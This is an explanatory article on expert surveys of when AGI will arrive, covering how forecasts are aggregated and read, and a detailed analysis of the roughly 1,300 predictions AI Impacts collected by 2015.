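# Expert surveys on when AGI will arrive, and the 1,300 predictions collected by 2015

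## Why forecasters ask AI experts when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and estimates of when somebody will range from a few years from now to the next century. Some people think it will never happen. One long-standing way to estimate the date is to ask people who work on AI and combine their answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 such surveys, the first from 1972. The research group AI Impacts (2015) collected about 1,300 public predictions, most of them survey answers.

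### What makes the date hard to forecast

Most forecasters work from past data. Someone predicting next month's electricity demand can fit a curve to years of earlier demand and check the prediction within weeks. Forecasters of AGI have no past arrivals to work from, and none of their predicted dates could have been proved right yet.

Forecasters also disagree about what they are forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, lists widely differing definitions. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers checked and revised it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work. Other writers require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and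 others require an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts also depend on whether the forecaster means the date such a system first exists in a laboratory or the date it shows up in the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Forecasters also have no single quantity to track, because AI systems do some things extremely well and others badly, and the gaps close at different rates. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that beats people in 80% of domains. How close AGI is then depends on how hard the other 20% turn out to be.

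### The case for asking anyway

Forecasters ask AI experts when AGI will arrive because some decisions have to be made before anyone knows the answer. If a funder of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, prefers a fifteen-year programme to a three-year one, the funder is betting on a date, even if nobody names a year. Asking experts at least makes the guess explicit, so other people can examine it. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defends the practice on roughly these grounds, saying it is worth doing when a decision must come sooner than the research that would settle the question. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) adds that it is not a cheap substitute for that research. Some critics hold that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy at all.

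Researchers also know things that the available data leaves out. Someone who trains models knows which ideas failed last month and were never published, a chip designer knows what the next generation of hardware will probably cost, and neither knows much about the other's work. Zhang and colleagues similarly reason that some parts of AI progress are hard to quantify, so forecasters ask the people closest to them.

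Forecasters also have a statistical reason to ask several experts, which is that averaging their answers can cancel out individual errors. Suppose five respondents, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, each name the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. They answer 2034, 2040, 2048, 2058 and 2070. If we treat these as plain guesses for now and AGI arrives in 2052, Ana guessed 18 years too early, Ben 12 and Chloe 4, while Dev guessed 6 years too late and Eva 18. The average miss is 11.6 years. But the average of the five answers is 2050, which is only two years off, because the early and late errors largely cancel.

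Some of that gain is arithmetic. The error of the average guess is never larger than the average error of the guesses, even if the guessers know nothing, so beating the typical member is not by itself evidence that a group knows anything. The average does well when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth, because their errors then partly cancel.

If the five answers stay the same but AGI arrives in 2035, Ana is one year early, everyone else is late, and the average is 15 years late. Perhaps all five believed that some obstacle would take decades to overcome. Asking five hundred more people with the same belief would not help. Because the answers are identical in both cases, nobody could tell from the survey alone which case had occurred.

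Each person's error can be split into a part that everyone shares, of typical size *s*, and a private part, of typical size *p*, that is independent from person to person and averages zero. The typical error of the average of *n* answers is then √(*s*² + *p*²/*n*). If *s* is 6 years and *p* is 8, one respondent is typically off by 10 years, the average of twenty by 6.3, and the average of two thousand by 6.0. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found a similar pattern in experiments, where averaging even two judges did better than using one, but adding more beyond about twenty helped very little. The main benefit of surveying thousands of researchers is probably a better picture of who disagrees with whom.

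The usual example of the wisdom of crowds comes from an English cattle show, where visitors paid sixpence to guess the dressed weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton published the results in 1907, with some errors in the figures. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked Galton's papers and found that the average of the 787 usable entries was 1,197 pounds, exactly what the ox weighed. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that much of the evidence for the wisdom of crowds consists of anecdotes like this one. The conditions also favoured accurate guesses. The entrants were competing for a prize, and they included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert at judging cattle, whereas AI researchers have had no earlier AGIs to practise on.

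Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, work out when to trust a group's middle answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that the members are alike. Suppose also that they err independently, and that each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. Then the chance that the middle answer is exactly right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. People who share evidence can all be misled by it at once. If members merely tend to be competent, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. This weaker result applies to AI researchers because they read the same papers and watch the same product launches.

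Averaging the answers also weakens the argument from scattered knowledge. If one respondent in a hundred knows something important, that fact changes only one answer in a hundred, and a plain average mostly hides its effect. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that simple averages give shared information its proper weight but give private information too little. Averaging therefore loses more information when the experts' separate knowledge is more important.

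Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, tests a partial remedy, which is to ask each person for an estimate and a guess at everyone else's average. Suppose the estimates average 2050 but respondents expected their peers to average 2055. The gap suggests that respondents' private knowledge favors an earlier date than common belief does, so Rilling's formula moves the group's estimate earlier by twice the gap, to 2040. The formula beat the plain average in all twelve sets of experimental data, which covered questions with checkable answers, such as calorie counts and basketball results.

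All this assumes that the people surveyed have some skill at forecasting. Morgan warns that extensive knowledge of a subject often provides little basis for predicting it, especially where human behaviour decides the outcome, as it may well do here through investment and regulation. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the systems but have no track record of predicting AGI. Superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually lack the technical knowledge. Nobody has data showing how to weigh one kind of expertise against the other.

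### Other ways to forecast AGI

Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods into four groups: expert surveys, trend extrapolation, models built on computing power, and crowd platforms with prediction markets. They also treat the spending of large technology firms as an indirect sign of what those firms expect.

Some forecasters extrapolate from trends in something measurable. The evaluation group METR, for instance, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extrapolation has the advantage of resting on observed data, but forecasters cannot use it to predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and they still have to decide what length of task would amount to AGI.

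Some forecasters model inputs, estimating when developers will have enough computing power for AGI. In the best-known example, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra took estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, projected when comparable resources would be available for AI, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. Forecasters using this method have to state every assumption. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them shift the forecast by decades.

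In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, while platforms such as Metaculus score people's forecasts. Both react to news faster than an annual survey can, and Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. Its community median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others. Markets work less well for distant events because traders must tie up money for years. AI Impacts also notes that a market cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout, and some people expect AGI to lead to human extinction.

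Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably does, but less than agreement between three independent sources would, because survey respondents see the trend charts, traders read the surveys, and modellers fill in uncertain inputs by judgement. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

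Polling is sometimes called "bottom-up" forecasting because it combines many people's separate judgements instead of relying on one model of AI progress. Elsewhere in forecasting, the term usually means forecasting the parts of a whole and adding them up. *Single level approaches*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, uses the example of forecasting tourism in each Australian state and adding the results to get the national total. Leaving out a state would make that total wrong. Survey respondents are all estimating the same thing, so the analyst takes the mean or median of their answers, and leaving one person out of a large survey changes very little.

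### How to read a survey forecast

A single year leaves out most of what a respondent thinks, so surveyors often ask for the three years by which the respondent gives AGI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. This is called a fixed-probabilities question. A fixed-years question instead gives the year and asks for the probability. Here are fuller answers from the same five invented people.

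| Respondent | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Ben | 2030 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Chloe | 2032 | 2048 | 2090 |
| Dev | 2035 | 2058 | 2110 |
| Eva | 2042 | 2070 | 2150 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, so the median 50% year is Chloe's, 2048. Surveyors like medians because extreme answers barely affect them. If Eva had written 2500 instead of 2070, the average would have jumped from 2050 to 2136, but the median would still be 2048. The likely headline, "experts expect AGI in 2048", would not quite match anyone's answer, since even Chloe thinks AGI is as likely to come after 2048 as before, and gives it a 10% chance by 2032.

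The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers. With five people, it runs from the second-earliest answer to the fourth, here from 2040 to 2058. In Galton's contest, it ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, by Wallis's corrected figures.

That interquartile range measures how much the five people disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. A person's uncertainty is the spread of years within their row of the table. Chloe's 10% and 90% years, for example, are 58 years apart. If all five had given Chloe's answers, the interquartile range would be zero, even though each of them would be very unsure. If each had instead kept their 50% year but been certain of the date to within a year, the interquartile range would still be 18 years.

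People also tend to make their own ranges too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, that all found this overconfidence. Physicists have shown it too. For over two decades, the published uncertainty range around the recommended speed of light excluded the value that measurement now supports. A good interviewer can challenge a range that seems too narrow. In Morgan's worked example, a colleague puts the longest likely drive to the airport at 45 minutes, then remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and settles on 65. Researchers who answer a questionnaire sent to thousands of people have no interviewer to challenge their estimates.

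To get an aggregate forecast, analysts combine everyone's answers into one probability curve. Zhang and colleagues fit a smooth two-parameter curve to each person's three points, then take the median of each parameter across the group. Another method is to average everyone's probabilities year by year. On their data, the two methods gave nearly the same year for a 50% chance of AGI, but the median method produced a steeper curve, with less probability at the early and late ends. Their fitted curves also eventually climb to 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks AGI may never come.

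Suppose the five invented respondents' curves put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 55%, 30%, 16%, 10% and 4%. The average is 23%, which none of them believes, and the median is 16%, a noticeable difference for a planner worried about early arrival. Morgan generally prefers to show the whole range of experts' judgements rather than combine them, because if the experts hold different theories of how the science works, the combined curve may represent none of them.

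## The collection of about 1,300 predictions assembled by 2015

In 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collected public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In 2015 AI Impacts expanded the list into a database of every such prediction that it knew about, including survey results. The term "human-level AI" covered several slightly different milestones. *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines*, an AI Impacts web page dated 5 June 2015, gives the total as around 1,300 predictions "of varying levels of quality".

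Later writers sometimes date the figure too late. Zhang and colleagues, for example, date it to 2018, but AI Impacts did not add predictions made after 2015.

### What makes up the total

AI Impacts counted ten surveys and 65 public statements, meaning predictions that someone volunteered in an article, book or interview. Its *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives the size of all but one of the surveys, so readers can roughly calculate the total number of predictions.

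| Source | Year | Who answered | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie poll | 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 |
| Bainbridge survey | 2005 | Technology experts, few of them in AI | 26 |
| AI@50 poll | 2006 | People at an AI anniversary conference | unknown |
| Klein poll | 2007 | "Friends" of a futurist | 888 |
| AGI-09 survey | 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 |
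| Winter Intelligence poll | 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI group | 2012 | People at AGI conferences | 72 |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy group | 2012 | People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 |
| Müller and Bostrom, top-100 group | 2013 | Leading AI researchers | 29 |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek group | 2013 | Members of the Greek AI association | 26 |
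| All surveys of known size | | | 1,207 |
| Public statements | various | Mostly AI researchers and futurists | 65 |
| Total | | | 1,272 |

The AI@50 respondents and some rounding probably account for the other 28 or so. AI Impacts' list of surveys includes two more sets of answers that do not belong in this sum. The transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, and AI Impacts counted their predictions among the public statements. The economist Robin Hanson asked about past progress, so his respondents named no dates.

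Most of the roughly 1,300 predictions come from an online poll in 2007 by the futurist Bruce Klein, which asked, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, the 888 replies came from "friends" of an unspecified kind, and about half gave dates before 2050. Nobody has published what these people did for a living or how much they knew about AI.

Their replies make up about 70% of the 1,272 predictions, so the other 384 have little influence on the median. If all 384 had been "never", the median would still have come from Klein's poll, at the year that 72% of Klein's respondents had named or thought too late. If all 384 had been earlier than anything in the poll, the median would have fallen at the year that 28% of the respondents had named or thought too late. It is therefore badly misleading to treat 1,300 as a count of independent expert judgements.

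AI Impacts took the median of each survey and compared the medians rather than pooling the predictions. This keeps Klein's poll from dominating the results, but it also gives a survey of 21 people as much weight as one of 888.

The other 319 survey answers come from a fairly small community. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity, collected 205 of them, the 35 from the Winter Intelligence conference and the 170 from Müller and Bostrom's four groups. Someone who regularly went to AGI meetings could have answered in 2009, 2011 and 2012 and been counted three times.

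Mainstream AI researchers are scarce in the collection. Leaving aside AI@50, they make up most of only three groups: Michie's computer scientists, the top-100 group and the Greek association. Those groups total 122 people, about a tenth of the collection, and 67 of them answered in 1972. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, similarly noted that most of the surveys had weaknesses, such as participants who mostly weren't AI scientists or who were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI.

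AI Impacts expects people who work on AGI to give dates that are too early. Optimists are more likely to join an AGI project, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But their work is also the closest to the question, so discarding their answers removes some expertise as well as bias.

### Close medians and scattered individuals

For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found that medians tended to fall between 2030 and 2055, depending on the group of predictors. Six surveys asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their medians all fell between 2040 and 2050. The public statements had a median of 2042, although AGI researchers and futurists favoured the early 2030s.

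Individual experts' answers appear to vary widely, even though a reader could easily conclude that experts in 2015 broadly agreed on a date in the 2040s. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the spread of answers to the Winter Intelligence poll, which the two ran at an FHI conference in January 2011. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those present. The lower and upper quartiles mark the ends of the middle half of the answers.

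| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest year named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% year | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% year | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Respondents disagreed widely about the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The middle half of their answers spanned 40 years, and the full range was more than a thousand years. Two respondents implied that human-level AI would never arrive. Three others put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%, so they could not give a year for 90%. The medians of the six surveys, by contrast, lie within ten years of one another.

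Medians from different surveys can be close together even when individuals disagree strongly, because a median reflects only the middle of a group's answers. As a rough calculation, if 35 people answer and the middle half of their answers span 40 years, the survey's median would typically differ from the population's true median by about six years. Several surveys of the same population could therefore easily have medians ten years apart. The six surveys' results look much as they would if every group had held the same wide mixture of opinions.

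Rounding brings the medians even closer together. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that respondents typically answered in whole decades, so a median was likely to be 2040 or 2050 rather than 2043.

Forecasters can also agree because they share a belief, such as one about how much funding matters, and if that belief is wrong, most of them will be wrong together. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports on a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. All but four were doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The surveyors asked them to imagine AGI research receiving $100 billion a year. Some forms mistakenly said $1 billion, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, but with either figure, people changed their dates by only a few years. Many respondents thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable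 researchers, which money would not speed up, and several thought that massive funding would slow the field down.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take their results "with a large grain of salt". The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, and some had come in groups whose members presumably thought alike. A month before IBM's Watson computer played against human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. This counts only slightly in the group's favour, because predicting a quiz match a month away has little in common with predicting an invention decades away.

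In one of the public statements, someone predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 3012. AI Impacts left this prediction off its chart.

### The two later-dated surveys

Two of the surveys since 2000 had medians after 2055. In one, William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science) when each of a long list of developments would happen. Few of them worked on AI. A sample of contributors included a director at the National Science Foundation, someone from a defence agency and someone from a computer company's laboratory. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* gives 2085 as the median year by which people would have the knowledge and computing power to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The respondents rated this development 5.6 out of 10 for its benefit to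 humanity.

The other late result comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Pollsters asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never", which leaves 18% for all earlier dates. The median answer was therefore "more than 50 years", which AI Impacts records as later than 2056. The median alone doesn't show how many respondents answered "never".

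Nobody seems to know exactly who the respondents were. Goertzel and colleagues describe them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, while AI Impacts cites a suggestion that many were probably college students. Some may also have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, which would make "never" a more natural answer. The original results are no longer online, so these points are hard to settle.

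Bainbridge's respondents mostly worked outside AI, and the AI@50 respondents mostly worked outside AGI. Their later dates could be because people who work closest to AGI give the earliest forecasts, because these two groups were answering harder questions, or both.

### The 1972 poll and the reputation of early forecasters

Some early AI researchers deserved their reputation for wild optimism. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling science's hardest problems by 1978. Responses to the oldest survey in the collection were more mixed.

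In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. Michie thought that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, and he offered the poll as a sample of subjective opinion.

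According to Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, 27% of respondents expected a computing system with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) AI Impacts takes the median to be 50 years, which pointed to 2022.

Fifty years is longer than the median wait in almost any later survey, which was usually thirty to forty years. In the post *Michie and overoptimism*, AI Impacts' founder Grace (2015) argues from this that researchers seem to have moved fairly soon after Dartmouth to something like modern views, rather than predicting "twenty years" every year.

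Grace also points out that the respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the expectations of people in the 20-to-50-year group were actually spread evenly across those years, the median wait would be about 42 years, ending in 2014. That is still no shorter than in most later surveys, so Grace's argument still holds.

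Judged by size, this poll should carry quite a lot of weight against the famous optimistic statements. Grace counts 63 respondents, perhaps because a few of the 67 skipped this question, and finds only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in MIRI's list. A twelfth appears to be the same poll, accidentally entered again from a second paper that reported it. Public statements may also overrepresent optimists. Muehlhauser suggests that many early researchers could have been more sceptical than the famous ones but had less reason to write their doubts down.

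But the poll came sixteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when some of researchers' early hopes had already failed. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, and finds that most researchers had recognised the difficulty of the problem by the early to mid 1970s. The same people might have answered differently in 1960, but Muehlhauser knows of no survey from then. The poll is good evidence that the field as a whole was not rash in 1972, but weak evidence about the decade before. Even in 1972, more than a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines by 1992.

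### Hanson's question about past progress

Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 before becoming known as an economist. *AI Progress Estimate* describes how he returned to an AI conference in 2012 and asked people who had spent twenty years in the field how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. Hanson's own guess was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and the others roughly agreed. He kept asking experts the question at conferences and private meetings until 2017, and had about ten answers when AI Impacts compiled its list.

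The method is appealing because people report on something they have seen. A researcher in computer vision knows what vision systems could do twenty years ago and what they can do now, whereas nobody has seen the future of AI. Looking back may also reduce the wishful thinking that affects people's plans for their own projects.

Hanson forecasts by dividing the time spent by the share of the distance covered. If a subfield covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, of which 180 remain. At 5%, the total is 400 years, of which 380 remain. The results therefore vary widely between subfields. Hanson stated the conclusion more loosely, as at least a century and perhaps a great many centuries.

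| Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
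| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The date these figures imply for AGI depends on which subfields matter. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson's full set of answers then gives 372 years from 2020, or 2392. If AGI required every subfield to reach human level, the date would be thousands of years later. AGI could come much sooner if a few subfields were enough or if one general method advanced many of them at once.

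The forecast also depends on progress continuing at a constant rate. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance, and that percentage doubles every ten years from now on, it reaches 80% after forty years and 100% about three years later. The straight-line method gives 380 years for the same subfield.

Hanson asked whether progress was accelerating, and the earliest respondents saw no acceleration, which partly supports extrapolating in a straight line. But researchers made that steady progress using rapidly growing computing power. If computing power grew a thousandfold while a subfield covered its first 10%, covering the rest at the same pace would take nine more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10²⁷. The long forecast can still be right if the field lacks ideas rather than computing power, but if computing power drives progress, the respondents' percentages probably understate how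 near the goal is.

In 2016, AI Impacts tested the method on a larger group by asking machine learning researchers a similar question. From 107 usable answers, it calculated a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's sample. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their area had been speeding up.

Part of the gap comes from how long people had been in the field. Hanson questioned only people with at least twenty years' experience. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, compared with 24 for those with under ten years' experience. We would expect this difference if progress had recently sped up, because only the veterans' averages would include the slower early years. Newcomers may also overrate the advances they have lived through, and eight people are too few to decide between these explanations.

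In 2013, Hanson recorded Cardie's estimate of 20% for natural language processing, which implied about eighty more years of work. Language models have since put the field decades ahead of that schedule.

### Different definitions of human-level AI

Much of the variation among the predictions may come from respondents forecasting different events. AI Impacts lists the wording each surveyor used. The Winter Intelligence definition below comes from the form Sandberg and Bostrom handed out.

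| Survey | The milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Michie | A computing system shows intelligence at the adult human level | 2022 |
| Bainbridge | People could build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
| AI@50 | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Klein | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |
| AGI-09 | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
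| Winter Intelligence | A machine can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050, by group |
| Kruel | AI is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |

A machine could meet some of these definitions long before others. An AI that designed better aircraft and proved harder theorems than any person would satisfy Kruel's definition, but it might still fail to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, if those aspects include embarrassment or a sense of humour. Klein's word "surpass" could mean doing better overall or at everything. None of these definitions specifies what the machine may cost to run, so it is unclear whether a system that matched a typical accountant at a thousand times the salary would count.

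The Turing test, in which an AI has to pass as human in conversation, is ambiguous. Some AGI-09 respondents asked which version the surveyors had in mind. The surveyors told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. AI Impacts doubts that all the respondents pictured the same test.

The AGI-09 survey also shows how much the choice of milestone matters, because the same 21 people gave dates for several. Their median 50% year was 2030 for an AI that could pass third grade (the school year for children of about eight), 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for science worthy of a Nobel prize. Changing the milestone therefore moved the median by up to 15 years, while the medians of the six surveys that asked for a 50% year differ by only ten. Those surveys may agree so closely partly because differences between the groups happened to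 offset differences between the definitions.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the full paper on the survey, reports that respondents strongly disagreed about when the milestones would be reached and in what order. One respondent thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because an AI taking the test would have to hide its superiority. Another thought an AI might pass third-grade exams through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. So nobody can correct for differing definitions by ranking them from easy to hard and adding a few years at each step, since experts would rank them differently.

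In the collection, more demanding definitions tend to go with later dates. Kruel's fairly narrow milestone has a median of 2035, while the two milestones that require a full equivalent of the human mind or brain have the latest medians. But about half of Kruel's interviewees worked on AGI, while few of Bainbridge's respondents worked on AI. Because the respondents differed along with the definitions, we can't separate the two effects using these surveys.

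The surveyors also attached different conditions to their questions. Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and Kruel asked them to assume favourable politics and economics as well. Someone who thought a catastrophe fairly likely could give an early date under those assumptions and a much later one without them. Bainbridge, Klein and the AI@50 pollsters asked for a time without mentioning probability. One person may answer with the year by which AI has even odds of arriving, and another with the single most likely year, which can be decades earlier if the respondent thinks AI might take centuries.

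## The 65 public statements in the collection

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but people who name a date for AI in a book, article or interview choose their own words, so anyone comparing their predictions must first decide what each one meant. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI analysed MIRI's list of predictions in 2012 and concluded that experts seemed to do no better than amateurs. AI Impacts edited the list in 2015, interpreted the statements differently and was less dismissive.

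### From 95 predictions to 65

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who compiled the list for MIRI, found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that they could read as giving a date for human-level AI. One was Armstrong's own prediction, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by that date.

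AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how the original 95 entries became 65. AI Impacts removed the summary results of large surveys, each of which had been listed as if it were one person's prediction. It also removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It then added some predictions.

Some entries had to be removed because of how they were collected. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a group of people who had apparently been asked to choose between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. The list included each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction and left out the other answers. If the question had mentioned 40 years instead, the list would have gained a set of 40-year predictions, almost regardless of what the group believed. Similarly, the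 list included the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Mitch Kapor, who bet against it.

These changes left the median date at 2030 but moved the mean from 2040 to 2046, based on Armstrong's reading of each statement.

### Turning a remark into a date

Armstrong reduced each statement to a single "median" date for human-level AI, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% probability. Some people predicted only a partial AI or only a superintelligent one. Armstrong left their dates uncorrected because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they could describe a range or an end date.

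An analyst's reading of a statement can change the recorded date by decades. Suppose that in 2010 one person says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but an analyst who treats the second remark as a range and takes its midpoint will record 2110 for the first person and 2060 for the second.

AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each statement. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest date by which the person implied that AI was less likely than not to have arrived. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest date by which the person implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived.

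"AI will arrive in about 2045" implies that AI is unlikely to exist before 2045 and likely to exist afterwards, so the maximum improbable year and the minimum probable year are both 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" implies that AI is less likely than not in 2080, so the maximum improbable year is 2080. The statement doesn't give a date when AI becomes likely, so the minimum probable year is left blank. "AI will obviously exist before 3000" gives a minimum probable year of 3000 and no maximum improbable year.

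The last column below applies Armstrong's rules to the same remarks, though the rules leave some doubt about the second and third.

| Remark | Maximum improbable year | Minimum probable year | Armstrong's single date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "Not by 2080" | 2080 | None | Probably 2080 |
| "Before 3000" | None | 3000 | 3000, or 2505 if said in 2010 and read as a range |

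AI Impacts' dates are limits on what people believed. Someone who is sure of AI by 3000 may well expect it centuries earlier, and someone who rules it out by 2080 may also doubt it by 2100. The year by which a person actually gives AI a 50% chance therefore lies at or before the minimum probable year, and at or after the maximum improbable year. Armstrong's method gives one number for each person, which is easier to work with but hides how little we can learn from "before 3000" about when that person expects AI.

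People who compile predictions still face this problem. The forecasting company FutureSearch used one definition of AGI for every researcher in its 2026 tracker of publicly stated dates, but conceded that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a similar list, questioned the date of 2035 beside a forecast by the research organisation Forethought. The reader understood Forethought to be predicting a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is, rather than in the decade after the forecast.

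### The dates people gave

Across the whole edited list, the median maximum improbable year is 2033 and the median minimum probable year is 2037. The mean of each is 2067, which AI Impacts calls "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates influence it so much. One statement predicts AI in 3012. If the mean covers all 65 statements, changing that date to 2037 would lower the mean by 15 years without changing the median.

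AI Impacts also divided the people into four groups. These are the results for predictions made since 2000, using the minimum probable year.

| Group | Statements | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The medians for futurists and for others come from only six people each. If each six were a random sample of their group, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all of them fell on the same side of the group's true median, so we would have to quote the whole range from the earliest answer to the latest to be about 97% sure of including it. The division between the two groups is also imprecise. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, explains that a colleague sorted people quickly, from personal knowledge and some web searches, and may have tended to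 classify confident believers in future technology as futurists.

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is based on more people. Grace reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers, or 11 of the 13, gave dates earlier than the median for the others. This could still be luck, since randomly dividing the 29 researchers into groups of 13 and 16 would produce a split at least this lopsided in the same direction about 6% of the time.

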